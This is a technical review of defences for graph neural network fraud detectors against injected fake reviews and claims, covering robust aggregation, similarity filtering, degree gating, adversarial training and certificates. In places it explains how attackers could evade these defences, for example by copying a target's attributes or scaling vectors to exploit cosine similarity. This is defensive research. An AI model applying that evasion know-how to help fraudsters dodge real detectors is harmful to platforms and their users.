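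A platform deciding what to do about its own detector would need more accurate price estimates. In one experiment, a defender used estimates that were typically off by a factor of two or three to decide which relations to trust. In 11 of 40 trials, the resulting detector did worse than one that ignored the graph, by up to 0.67 in AUC. The harm came from trusting relations that were cheap to manipulate because the defender thought they were expensive.

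The market price of a fake account might approximate the cost of a new identity, but it would not include the cost of building up a year of plausible reviews or delaying a campaign by a month. For medical claims, the main obstacle may be finding a doctor willing to sign a false diagnosis, which has no public price.

There is even less evidence from real platforms. None of the attack studies described here targeted a deployed fraud detector, and none reports a gang using an optimised graph injection. Fraudsters do create cover activity, such as the regular reviews that Dou and colleagues describe, but they can do this by intuition, without a surrogate model or a copy of the graph. They could plausibly move from such camouflage to computed attacks, but this has not been documented.

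A successful attack would also be hard to recognise, because the platform would see only some new reviews and some old ones that its detector classifies as benign. The platform could look for such attacks by removing each recent batch of records from a stored copy of the graph and scoring the older ones again. If a group of old reviews became much more suspicious without the new ones, investigators would have a reason to examine both. This would not prove an attack, because honest new reviews can also lower a fake review's suspicion score by chance.

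## Defending by limiting the influence of neighbours

Choi and colleagues did not test MonTi against any dedicated defence. They suggest adapting existing graph defences to fraud detectors, checking whether a target's neighbours fall into distinct groups, and training on simulated attacks, but report no results for these ideas. Most of the evidence on defences comes from citation graphs, or from fraud graphs where the attacker rewires existing nodes. This evidence may not apply to injection attacks on fraud detectors, because neighbours in a citation graph usually share a label, and an attacker who only adds links between existing nodes can't choose the new neighbours' attributes.

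### Replacing the mean with a median

An attack node influences a target through the aggregation step, so one defence is to change that step. In robust aggregation, a minority of bad neighbours cannot move the result far. Take the earlier target with four neighbours of value +1, and attack nodes of value −1:

| Attack nodes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
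| 3 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | a tie between −1 and 1 |
| 5 | −0.11 | −1 |

The median stays at +1 until there are as many attack nodes as original neighbours. The median also removes the advantage of extreme attributes. For a target with 40 original neighbours, four attack nodes with the value −10 bring the mean down to 0 but leave the median at +1.

Taking the median does not protect an isolated target, because the first attack node becomes its only neighbour and sets the median. If the detector also counts the target's own value, as a GCN does, one attack node produces a tie and two form a majority. By the earlier rough estimate, MonTi's attack nodes make up at most 10% of a typical target's neighbours on GossipCop-S and 13% on YelpChi, well short of a majority. On LifeIns they could reach 56%, which would let the attacker control the median.

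Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. For an aggregation $t$ and $n$ values $X$, it is

$$\epsilon^*(t, X) = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde{X}} \lVert t(X) - t(\tilde{X}) \rVert = \infty\right\}$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the data after $m$ of the values have changed. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, since one sufficiently extreme value can move it anywhere. For the median it is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, or about one half, which is the best possible. With seven values, an attacker needs four.

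A high breakdown point does not guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose a target has three neighbours at +1 and two at −1, so the median is +1. Adding two attack nodes at −1 changes the median to −1, although they are only two of the seven neighbours. The median is still within the range of the original values, so it has not formally broken down, but the detector may now label the target benign. Fraud nodes often have mixed neighbourhoods like this, where an attacker may need far fewer attack nodes than there are original neighbours.

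### The soft medoid and soft median

A GNN aggregates vectors rather than single numbers, and training needs useful gradients. The medoid extends the median to vectors by choosing the input vector with the smallest total distance to the others. But only the chosen neighbour then receives a gradient, so the network learns nothing from the rest. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced the hard choice with a weighted average, the soft medoid:

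$$t_{\text{SM}}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q \rVert\right)}$$

A neighbour close to most of the others gets a large weight $s_i$, and a remote one gets a weight near zero. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The result approaches the medoid as $T$ approaches 0 and the mean as $T$ becomes very large.

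With four original neighbours at +1 and three attack nodes at −1, the total distance is 6 for each original neighbour and 8 for each attack node. At $T = 1$, an original neighbour gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of an attack node, and the soft medoid is 0.82. At $T = 0.2$, the soft medoid is almost exactly 1, and at $T = 10$ it is 0.24, not far above the mean of 0.14.

Geisler and colleagues prove that the soft medoid has the best possible breakdown point at every finite temperature. If the attack nodes are a minority and move further away, their values grow in proportion to the distance, but their weights shrink exponentially, so their total contribution shrinks towards zero. The proof provides little information about attack nodes at a moderate distance, where limits on attributes keep them. In tests on Cora ML, a citation graph, a GCN with a soft medoid at $T = 50$ had the best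 possible breakdown point but was no more robust to added links than an ordinary GCN.

Lower temperatures helped, but they reduced accuracy on the clean graph. Accuracy was 82.3% at $T = 1$, the same as for an ordinary GCN, and 77.0% at $T = 0.2$, the most robust setting. The hard medoid reached only 72.4%. Resistance to changed attributes also worsened as resistance to changed links improved, which could matter for fraud detection because a gang can edit its own reviews.

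These lower-temperature models also used graph diffusion, which gives each node weighted links to nodes several steps away. Geisler and colleagues added it because nodes with few neighbours are difficult to protect. With so few values to aggregate, an outlier is hard to distinguish from a normal neighbour, and a few added links form a majority. Diffusion alone gave almost no robustness to added links, but with the soft medoid it made low-degree nodes up to eight times as robust as in a GCN.

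In a weighted aggregation, the attacker needs a majority of the weight rather than of the neighbours. Suppose the target's four original neighbours have four links each and the attack nodes link only to the target. With GCN weights, three attack nodes have a combined weight of 0.75, against 0.76 for the four neighbours and the target. Attack nodes with few links therefore have an advantage here too.

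The soft medoid compares every neighbour with every other, which takes about 14,000 comparisons for a typical YelpChi review with 168 links. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, proposed a cheaper version, the soft median. It first takes the median of each attribute separately, which gives a central vector $\bar{x}$, and then weights each neighbour by its distance from that vector:

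$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_i \rVert / (T\sqrt{q})\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_j \rVert / (T\sqrt{q})\right)}$$

where $q$ is the number of attributes. The breakdown point is the same, and the example with three attack nodes again gives 0.82 at $T = 1$.

The soft median was tested on Cora ML against an attacker who could change a number of links equal to 10% of those in the graph. The attacker designed the changes against an ordinary GCN and then applied them to the other models.

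| Accuracy on Cora ML (%) | No attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 64.5 |
| GCN without links between dissimilar nodes | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| PPRGo | 82.6 | 70.0 |
| PPRGo with soft median | 82.1 | 77.0 |
| Diffusion with soft medoid | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| Diffusion with soft median | 82.4 | 75.2 |

PPRGo is a GNN that replaces several rounds of message passing with one weighted aggregation over a wider neighbourhood. With the soft median as a defence, it had a 12.5-point lead over the GCN. The soft median accounts for only 7 of those points, because PPRGo lost less accuracy than the GCN even without a defence.

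The soft median also helped on a graph of 111 million papers, where the attacker worked directly on the victim model and could change a number of links equal to a quarter of those the target had. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time against plain PPRGo and 30% against PPRGo with the soft median. Geisler and colleagues still warn that their defence, like most, can give a "false sense of robustness".

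### Cutting dissimilar neighbours

Similarity filtering judges each neighbour by comparing it with the target rather than with the other neighbours. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, start from the finding that the most damaging attacks link nodes with different attributes and labels. Their defence measures the cosine similarity of the two nodes' representations in each layer,

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u \rVert \, \lVert h_v \rVert}$$

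and divides it by the sum over all of $u$'s neighbours to get a weight. The node itself has a weight of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity, and the neighbours share the rest. A small trained function then removes links whose weights are too low. Finally, each layer mixes its weights with those of the previous layer, so that the set of links doesn't change abruptly.

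If a target has four original neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.9 to it, and an attack node with a similarity of 0.1, each original neighbour gets a weight of 0.20 and the attack node gets 0.02. The trained function may then remove the attack node. But if the attack node copies the target's attributes, its similarity is 1 and its first-layer weight is 0.18, more than the 0.16 each original neighbour gets.

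Copying the target's attributes limits the attacker, because a near-copy of an obviously fake review adds evidence of fraud to the aggregation. Imitation should work best for targets whose own attributes already look benign, since a near-copy then adds benign-looking attributes and dilutes the evidence from the other neighbours. The attacker can also exploit cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. If the permitted ranges allow it, an attack node with every attribute ten times the target's still has a similarity of 1 and outweighs ordinary neighbours in the sum.

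The QUGIA attack works roughly this way, starting from a copy of the target. GNNGuard and other defences hardly weakened it on citation graphs.

Similarity filters are also less useful on fraud graphs. In YelpChi, reviews of the same product in the same month have similar attributes but mostly different labels, so similarity is a poor guide to which neighbours to trust. For graphs in which linked nodes tend to differ, Zhang and Zitnik compare the nodes' structural roles, such as the pattern of links around them, instead of their attributes. An injection attacker can partly imitate these roles too, since it chooses the links of its own nodes. GNNGuard was also designed for poisoning attacks, and although its weights still apply when the attack comes after training, the original design does not address that case.

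### Protection from CARE-GNN and GAGA

CARE-GNN and GAGA were built to handle camouflage rather than injected nodes, but their designs also limit some injection attacks. CARE-GNN filters a node's neighbours by how similar their predicted labels are to its own. When a fake review looks fake by itself, the filter tends to drop benign-looking attack nodes as too different, but it lets the same nodes through when the review is well disguised. Well-disguised reviews therefore get the least protection, even though detecting them depends most on evidence from their neighbours.

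Attack nodes that are selected take the place of original neighbours, so they can have more influence than they would if the detector averaged all neighbours.

In GAGA, attack nodes enter the unknown group because they have no label. If a target has two known fraudulent neighbours, two known benign ones and six unknown ones, ten attack nodes would make up half of an ordinary mean. In GAGA they make up 63% of the unknown group, but the vectors for the two labelled groups stay the same, so the detector can still use them. However, the attacker can change the labelled groups two steps away by linking an attack node to both the target and a known benign review, which makes that review a two-step neighbour of the target.

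This protection lasts only while the attack nodes have no label. If a platform kept updating GAGA's labels from its own filter, every attack node that passed the filter would join the known benign group. The gang would then influence a group that GAGA otherwise keeps out of its reach.

MonTi's results with a GCN surrogate are consistent with grouping neighbours giving some protection, but not on every graph. GAGA held up much better than CARE-GNN on GossipCop-S but worse on LifeIns, possibly because far fewer nodes in LifeIns had labels.

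### When the evidence of fraud is also a minority

Robust aggregation assumes that most neighbours are informative, but a fraud node may have only a few fraudulent neighbours. In the earlier example, the fraud node has one fraudulent neighbour at 0.9 and five benign ones at 0.1. The mean of its neighbours is 0.23, compared with 0.10 for a node whose six neighbours are all benign. The median is 0.10 for both, so it removes the only evidence that distinguishes them. The soft medoid at $T = 1$ gives 0.106, which is hardly better.

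No choice of temperature fully avoids this problem, because the aggregation receives one unusual vector in either case and cannot distinguish a fraudster's from an attacker's. A platform would probably lose more from robust aggregation on a fraud graph than the 5 points of accuracy that Geisler and colleagues measured on Cora ML at the lowest temperature. The loss should depend on how often fraud nodes are outnumbered among the neighbours of other fraud nodes, as they usually are in YelpChi.

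A similarity filter has a related drawback. If a disguised fraudster is linked to an undisguised one, the filter weakens the link because the two look different. GAGA mostly avoids this problem when the undisguised neighbour is labelled as fraud, because that neighbour is then the only member of the known fraud group. If the neighbour has no label, its features are lost in the average of the unknown group.

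Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim provide some direct evidence from fraud graphs. They attacked several detectors by letting fraud nodes change their own links, with a budget of 2 and identities that were easy to obtain. The GNNGuard-style and BWGNN-style models are their own adaptations of those designs.

| AUC before → after the attack | YelpChi | Amazon reviews | S-FFSD | Tolokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
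| Neural network without the graph | 0.836 | 0.975 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| R-GCN | 0.915 → 0.043 | 0.976 → 0.739 | 0.878 → 0.325 | 0.811 → 0.649 |
| GNNGuard-style | 0.917 → 0.169 | 0.976 → 0.912 | 0.868 → 0.567 | 0.808 → 0.637 |
| BWGNN-style | 0.902 → 0.593 | 0.978 → 0.967 | 0.867 → 0.715 | 0.831 → 0.729 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.846 → 0.773 | 0.974 → 0.967 | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.747 → 0.705 |

The GNNGuard-style model is almost as good as R-GCN on the clean graphs, so the filter did little harm to performance there. Under attack, its performance fell less than R-GCN's on three of the four graphs, but it was still worse than the model without the graph on all four. BWGNN, which Choi and colleagues left out of their experiments, held up better than the GNNGuard-style model on every graph, even though its designers built in no defence.

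CARE-GNN lost the least on three graphs and tied for the smallest loss, to within 0.004, on Amazon. However, its clean AUC is close to the graph-free model's, and well below it on S-FFSD. If a detector gains little from a node's neighbours, an attacker can take little away, so part of CARE-GNN's apparent robustness may come from using the graph poorly.

The attacks on these models may also have been too weak. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim designed their most thorough search for R-GCN and tree-based models. It typically lowered the worst-case AUC of ordinary nonlinear detectors by 0.108 more than their earlier attacks had. A similar search might find larger losses for the GNNGuard-style model, BWGNN and CARE-GNN.

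### Ignoring relations with too few links

Robust aggregation and filtering both have trouble with nodes that have few neighbours. With degree gating, the detector aggregates over a relation only if the node has at least $\tau$ links of that type, and otherwise treats the relation as absent.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim justify this with an exposure bound, a limit on how far an attack can move a node's score. For a detector with one round of mean aggregation in each relation and an attacker who only adds links, it is

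$$|\text{change in score}| \le \Lambda \sum_r \lVert W_r \rVert \, D_{v,r} \, \frac{b_r}{d_r + b_r}$$

Here $d_r$ is the number of links the node has in relation $r$, $b_r$ is the number the attacker adds, and $D_{v,r}$ is the largest distance between an added neighbour and the current average. The norm $\lVert W_r \rVert$ measures how heavily the detector relies on the relation, and $\Lambda$ measures how steeply the score responds. The last factor is the attack nodes' share of the neighbours, as in the earlier calculation for mean aggregation.

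If adding one link costs $c_r^{+}$, one unit of budget can change the score by at most

$$\frac{\Lambda \lVert W_r \rVert D_{v,r}}{c_r^{+}(d_r + 1)}$$

Other things being equal, an isolated node is therefore ten times as exposed as one with nine links. In FDCompCN, the graph of Chinese companies, between 70% and 91% of fraudulent firms have no neighbours in a given relation. For these firms, a single added neighbour supplied the whole average, and the graph detectors' performance collapsed. With a gate, the relation affects only nodes with at least $\tau$ links, so $d_r$ in the bound is never below $\tau$.

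The bound guarantees safety but is often conservative. On synthetic graphs, a version for linear detectors guaranteed safety only up to 29% to 69% of the budget the attacker actually needed to make the graph useless. Adding layers loosens the bound further because their constants multiply.

Suppose half of all reviews have no same-user links, the other half have five, and the attacker can add two. Without a gate, the attacker can give an isolated fake review two neighbours at −1, making the average of its neighbours −1. With a gate at three links, the detector ignores those neighbours because the review has too few links. A fake review with five neighbours at +1 stays above the gate, and the two added neighbours lower its average only to 0.43. The gate therefore preserves useful evidence for connected reviews while preventing the attacker from creating false evidence for isolated ones.

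Dropping the relation would lose the evidence for every review, and reducing its weight would reduce the useful and harmful effects together. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that a gate does better than either under these conditions:

- Fraud nodes have a larger share of fraudulent neighbours on the relation than benign nodes do.
- Some nodes of each class are isolated on the relation, and the others have $d$ links, with $\tau \le d$.
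- The attacker can add at least one link per node, but fewer than $\tau$, and too few to cancel the evidence around connected nodes.
- The attacker can't afford to remove enough links to take a connected node below the gate.

The proof covers linear detectors on a simplified random graph with one relation. If the attacker can add $\tau$ links, the advantage disappears. In the example, three attack nodes would open the gate for an isolated review, and its average would be −1, the same as without a gate.

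On real graphs, gating beat both alternatives on only 2 of the 17 relations tested. On the same-user relation in YelpChi, where 82% of fake reviews are isolated, it gained up to 0.021 in AUC. On an identity relation in S-FFSD, the simulated card payments, 26% of the fraud is isolated and the gain reached 0.061. In all 14 settings where gating won, the attacker's budget was too small to open the gate. On other relations, choosing the gate from validation data sometimes lowered AUC, by up to 0.022.

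The results match the theory well, but the practical benefit is small. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also built a complete procedure that selects a gated detector, an ungated one or one that doesn't use the graph. On the real graphs, it selected the detector without the graph in 82% of cases, and including the gated option did not improve the average AUC.

Injection could also make a gate easier to open than these experiments suggest, because a gang controls the account that posted its fake review and can add a same-user link with each further review. Three more reviews would open a gate set at three links, unless the platform limits how much a new account can post. The average gang in the MonTi experiments on YelpChi had 25 attack nodes, and a gate set above 25 would exclude nearly all same-user evidence.

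The exposure bound may be more useful for deciding which links a platform should make harder to create. The platform could, for example, require identity checks for accounts or proof of purchase for reviews. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim made one relation at a time impossible to manipulate and calculated how much larger a budget the attacker then needed. In 85% of these trials the required budget didn't change, because the cheapest attack didn't depend on that relation. For a linear model, protecting the relation with the highest exposure per unit of cost was best in 15 of 16 cases, most of them on synthetic graphs. Protecting the most informative or the cheapest relation was best in at most 7. For a model based on boosted trees, however, choosing by exposure per unit of cost was best on only 2 of 5 graphs.

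### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can look strong because the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven well-known ones before running any experiments. The seven included GNNGuard, a soft median model, and Jaccard-GCN, which removes links between nodes with dissimilar attributes. In their experiments, the attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence.

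All seven defences were less robust than their designers had reported. Most were no better or only slightly better than an undefended GCN, and some were worse. The largest failure was SVD-GCN, which tries to remove unusual links by replacing the table of links with a simpler approximation. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% and 9% in two of the four attack settings. In the earlier soft median study, where the attacker designed the changes on an ordinary GCN, SVD-GCN had kept an accuracy of 72%.

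Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Against a filter, an attacker can search only among links that the filter will keep. If part of a defence blocks the gradients, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation or switch it off while designing the attack, then test the result on the complete defence. For SVD-GCN, Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of each added link would survive the defence's low-rank approximation, and avoided using the attack budget on links that it would remove.

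The advice to switch off filters fits an odd MonTi result on YelpChi, where a GCN surrogate worked much better against CARE-GNN than a CARE-GNN surrogate did. The GCN may have acted as a rough version of CARE-GNN with its filter switched off. Until someone attacks CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA with methods adapted to each, their published rates are better read as a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker could do.

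These adaptive attacks changed links between existing nodes in citation graphs, so their success rates don't apply directly to injected reviews or claims. Few fraudsters would know a platform's defence in the detail these attacks require. But an attacker can get past a similarity filter by making the attack nodes resemble the target, which takes much less knowledge than the full attack.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

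*GPromptShield* (2026) also argues that defences are weak when they rely on one property to separate attack links from real ones, because an attacker can design links that preserve that property. It suggests instead using detectors trained on a range of simulated attack links.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, look for a property with a firmer theoretical basis than similarity. Their method first groups the nodes with k-means clustering and uses the groups as provisional labels $y$. It then calculates how difficult these labels are to learn from the graph,

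$$\mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\, y^{\top} H^{-1} y}{N}$$

where $H$ measures the similarity of every pair of nodes after aggregation and $N$ is the number of nodes. A lower value gives a better guarantee on the model's error. KCES removes each link in turn, measures how much this quantity changes, and then deletes the links with the largest changes. It needs no training and works with any GNN.

Jia and colleagues tested KCES on attacks that alter links before training, but not on injected nodes or fraud graphs, and it could have trouble with both. The groups that k-means finds may not match the fraud and benign classes, particularly when fraud is rare and disguised. Because the score uses the absolute size of the change, a link can also score highly when removing it makes the labels harder to learn, and KCES may then delete useful evidence. An attacker with the whole graph could also calculate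 the scores and choose low-scoring links, without access to the detector.

Defences remain weaker for nodes with few links. In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Jaccard-GCN and the SVD defence on Cora and Citeseer after an attack had added false links amounting to 25%. Both defences were less accurate for low-degree nodes than for well-connected ones. An ordinary GCN has the same gap even on a clean graph, so the attack does not cause all of it. Still, a defended model's overall accuracy can hide poor results for the nodes that are easiest to attack.

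Fang and colleagues' method, De2GNN, removes links between dissimilar nodes and, where a node has few links, adds links to similar nodes. It also builds a second graph that ignores the existing links and connects each node to those with the most similar attributes. A trained attention step combines the results from the two graphs. They report that the method improves predictions for low-degree nodes on three benchmark graphs.

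They describe the second graph as independent of the attack. This is true if the attacker changes only links, but not if the attacker injects records and the platform rebuilds the graph as new records arrive. A gang could post a near-copy of its fake review, and the defence would connect the two because their attributes match, even if the gang had not linked them.

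## Training on attacks and proving limits on the damage

The defences covered so far change which neighbours a detector uses or how it combines them. A platform can also train its detector on simulated attacks (adversarial training), or have it classify many altered copies of the graph and take a vote. Voting makes it possible to prove that a limited number of attack nodes cannot change the label.

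### Fitting the detector to attacked graphs

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i} \ell\left(f_\theta(G')_i,\ y_i\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(G)$ contains every attacked graph within the budget, $\ell$ measures the detector's error on a node, and the sum runs over the labelled nodes. The inner part finds the attack that does the most damage to the current detector, and the outer part finds weights for which even the worst attack does little damage. Solving this exactly is infeasible, so training alternates between attacking the current model and adjusting its weights to fit the attacked graph.

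Suppose a detector computes a score from a review's own value and the average of its neighbours, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A fake review has the value +1, and attack nodes have lowered its neighbours' average from +1 to −0.2. The score is −0.08, so the detector classifies the review as benign. Training on this attack would shift weight towards the review's own value. With equal weights, the score is 0.4 and the detector catches the review. But the detector now relies less on neighbours, which provide the evidence that exposes disguised fraud. A disguised fake review, with a value of −1 and neighbours at +1, scores 0 rather than 0.8.

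### Perfect scores from memorising the graph

Gosch and colleagues found a flaw in how researchers had tested adversarial training. In the usual set-up, the training graph already includes the test nodes and their links, though not their labels, so only the attacker's changes are new at test time. A model could therefore store the clean graph and use it at test time instead of the graph it is given. It would be perfectly robust without losing accuracy, because it would ignore every change.

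Earlier studies combined adversarial training with self-training, in which one model predicts the labels of the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions. The first model makes its predictions on the clean graph, so they give the second model information about the clean test nodes. When Gosch and colleagues separated the two techniques, most of the robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust. One flexible model kept almost the same accuracy under very strong attacks because it had memorised which predicted label went with which node attributes.

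The same problem would affect any defence tested in the set-up of Choi and colleagues, where only the attack nodes are new. A detector that deleted every unfamiliar node would get a perfect robustness score there, but it would be useless to a platform, which has to score new reviews. A fair test would add honest new reviews along with the attack nodes.

### Results on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiments with the test nodes left out of the training graph. They also limited the attack to changing at most half of each node's links on most graphs. Earlier attacks had a budget only for the whole graph. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the links allowed 798 changes, and most papers had fewer than three links, so an attacker could replace a paper's entire neighbourhood.

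The table gives results for Citeseer, a citation graph, when the attacker could change a number of links equal to 25% of those around the targets. GPRGNN is a GNN that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

| Accuracy on Citeseer (%) | No attack | Attack with a limit per node | Attack without that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, trained on the limited attack | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
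| Soft median with diffusion | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, trained on the limited attack | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN, trained on the unlimited attack | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training helped GPRGNN far more than the GCN, probably because training can change little about how a GCN uses a node's neighbours. The attacks were designed for each model, so these results are more trustworthy than tests with a fixed attack.

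GPRGNN did best against whichever attack it had trained on. The differences are only 1.6 and 3.4 points, with standard errors of about 4, so they are weak evidence that a detector learns the particular attack it sees. For each of the other four models, one kind of training worked better against both attacks.

The evidence is clearer that the training attack affects what a model learns about the graph. On a small social network, GPRGNN almost stopped using the links when it was trained on attacks with no limit per node, but still used them when it was trained with the limit. This matters for LifeIns, where attack nodes can outnumber a claim's original neighbours. An insurer that trained its detector on such attacks might get a model that barely uses the graph.

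The method also worked on Squirrel, a graph with strong heterophily. Under the limited attack, GPRGNN's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.4% with ordinary training, but only from 37.8% to 33.8% with adversarial training.

### Training against injected nodes

Gosch and colleagues' attacks only add and remove links between existing nodes. If the attack adds nodes, the inner problem also includes choosing their attributes, and the graph grows during training. The attack nodes have no labels, so the sum still covers only the original nodes. A fraud detector would also need a different inner objective, in which the simulated attacker tries to hide only the fraud nodes, because a gang gains nothing from making honest reviews look fake.

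If attack nodes appear only around fraud during training, the detector may learn to treat unusual new neighbours as a sign of fraud and start flagging honest reviews that have them. Placing simulated attack nodes around honest reviews as well should reduce this problem.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. MonTi needs many rounds of training even against a single fixed model, and adversarial training needs a new attack after every adjustment of the detector's weights. Keeping one attack generator and updating it a little each time could reduce the computation, but the attacks would be weak if the updates didn't keep up with changes in the detector.

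No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests adversarial training against injected nodes. Such a test would need to include attacks the detector had not trained on. For example, a detector trained on MonTi's attack nodes might learn to discount extreme attributes, which would not help against QUGIA's near-copies. New attacks also keep appearing. Kohli and Sikdar published one in March 2026 that needs neither a surrogate model nor any training, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* introduced another attack in July.

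### What a certificate guarantees

A detector that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a new one, as Mujkanovic and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof about every possible attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model labels correctly and for which the proof holds. They require both because a certificate only guarantees that the label stays the same. If the detector labels a fake review benign, a certificate guarantees that the review will keep that wrong label.

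Certificates and adversarial training can work together. On Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues calculated the share of nodes that would provably keep their correct label if an attacker added any three links. It was 2% for an ordinary GCN, 44% for GPRGNN and about 70% for GPRGNN with adversarial training. But these certificates cover only links between existing nodes, and an attack node can bring dozens of links at once.

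### Node-aware bi-smoothing

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for injected nodes. The method makes many random copies of the graph. In each copy, it deletes each node and its links with probability $p_n$, then deletes each remaining link with probability $p_e$. The GNN classifies the target in every copy, using the target's own attributes if the target was deleted. The final prediction is the most common label.

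An attack can affect only the copies in which at least one of its links survives. An attack node is harmless in a copy if the method deletes it, or if all its links disappear. A link disappears when the method deletes either the link itself or the node at the other end. For $\Delta$ attack nodes with at most $k$ links each, the probability that no injected link survives is therefore at least

$$q = \left(p_n + (1 - p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{k}\right)^{\Delta}$$

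In that fraction of copies, the vote is the same as without the attack. The proof assumes the worst about the rest. If the winning label had a share $p_A$ of the votes before the attack and the runner-up had $p_B$, the winner keeps at least $q\,p_A$, while the runner-up gets at most $q\,p_B + (1 - q)$. The label cannot change as long as

$$q\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1$$

Even a unanimous vote satisfies this only if $q$ is above one half. With two labels, the winning label needs more than $1/(2q)$ of the vote.

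The formula also shows why the certificate needs a limit on how many links each attack node can have. Suppose $p_n$ and $p_e$ are both 0.9 and a gang adds ten attack nodes.

| Links allowed per attack node | Probability that no injected link survives | Votes the winning label needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 96% |
| no limit | 0.35 | no certificate possible |

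An attack node survives in one copy out of ten. If a surviving node has only five links, they will probably all be deleted. If it has thousands, at least one is almost certain to remain, so the only protection is to delete the node itself. The probability of deleting ten such nodes is $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. Deleting nodes is also essential when they have few links, because if the method deleted only links, the probability of removing all 50 links of ten five-link attack nodes would be $0.9^{50}$, or 0.005.

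Lai and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 copies of two citation graphs. The vote shares are estimates from these samples, so each guarantee has a 1% chance of error. On Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 72.9% against any ten attack nodes with up to five links each, and 72.1% with up to ten links each. On Citeseer it was 66.6% in both cases. A version that deleted only links could not certify any node against three attack nodes.

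The smoothed model's accuracy on the clean graph was 73.5% on Cora-ML and 67.4% on Citeseer, compared with 81.6% and 70.0% for an ordinary GCN. Obtaining the certificates therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 and 3 percentage points.

These results are less impressive than they look because the deletion rates leave very little of the graph. With both at 0.9, a paper with six links has no neighbours in 99.4% of the copies. The vote then depends almost entirely on the paper's own attributes, which attack nodes cannot change. The certificates on Cora-ML cover about 100 five-link attack nodes on average, which is possible under the formula only with deletion rates near 0.9. Lai and colleagues excluded settings that were less accurate than a network that ignores the graph, so the model must still have gained something from training on the links.

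The method also works against poisoning if the platform trains a new model on every copy. With 1,000 copies of Cora-ML, certified accuracy against ten attack nodes with five links each was 35.1%. Excluding copies in which the target had no neighbours from the vote raised it to 55.4%, with a clean accuracy of 81.9%. This version assumes that an attacker adds no more links to a target than the target already has. A gang on LifeIns could break that assumption, since the average attack has 19 nodes and the average claim has 15 links.

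Lai and colleagues also ran an actual attack, HAO, with 50 attack nodes on Cora-ML. The accuracy of an ordinary GCN fell from 81.6% to 76.4%. One smoothed model fell only from 81.4% to 80.8%, but its certified accuracy was zero. The smoothed model with the best certificate fell to 76.2%, and even its certified accuracy was only 2.1%. So a defence can resist a known attack well without any guarantee, and the version with the strongest guarantee may not perform best in practice.

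### One attack for many targets

Bi-smoothing certifies each target separately, as if the attacker could use a different set of attack nodes for each one. But a gang has to hide all its targets with the same set. Suppose it can add 20 links, and each of five fake reviews takes eight links to hide. The gang could hide any one of them, so separate certificates cover none. But it can hide at most two, so at least three will keep their labels. A collective certificate guarantees how many targets are safe in this way, but doesn't identify which ones.

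Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, built such a certificate on top of bi-smoothing. They first limit the probability that any attack node reaches a given target in a random copy. If $a$ is the number of direct links from attack nodes to the target, and $b$ the number of paths of two links, then for a GNN with two rounds of message passing

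$$P(\text{reached}) \le 1 - (1 - s)^{a}\,(1 - s^2)^{b}, \qquad s = (1 - p_e)(1 - p_n)$$

The target's label cannot change if this probability is less than half the gap between the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. With deletion rates of 0.9, $s$ is 0.01, and ten direct links reach the target in at most 9.6% of copies. These links therefore cannot change the target's label if the winning label leads by more than 19 percentage points.

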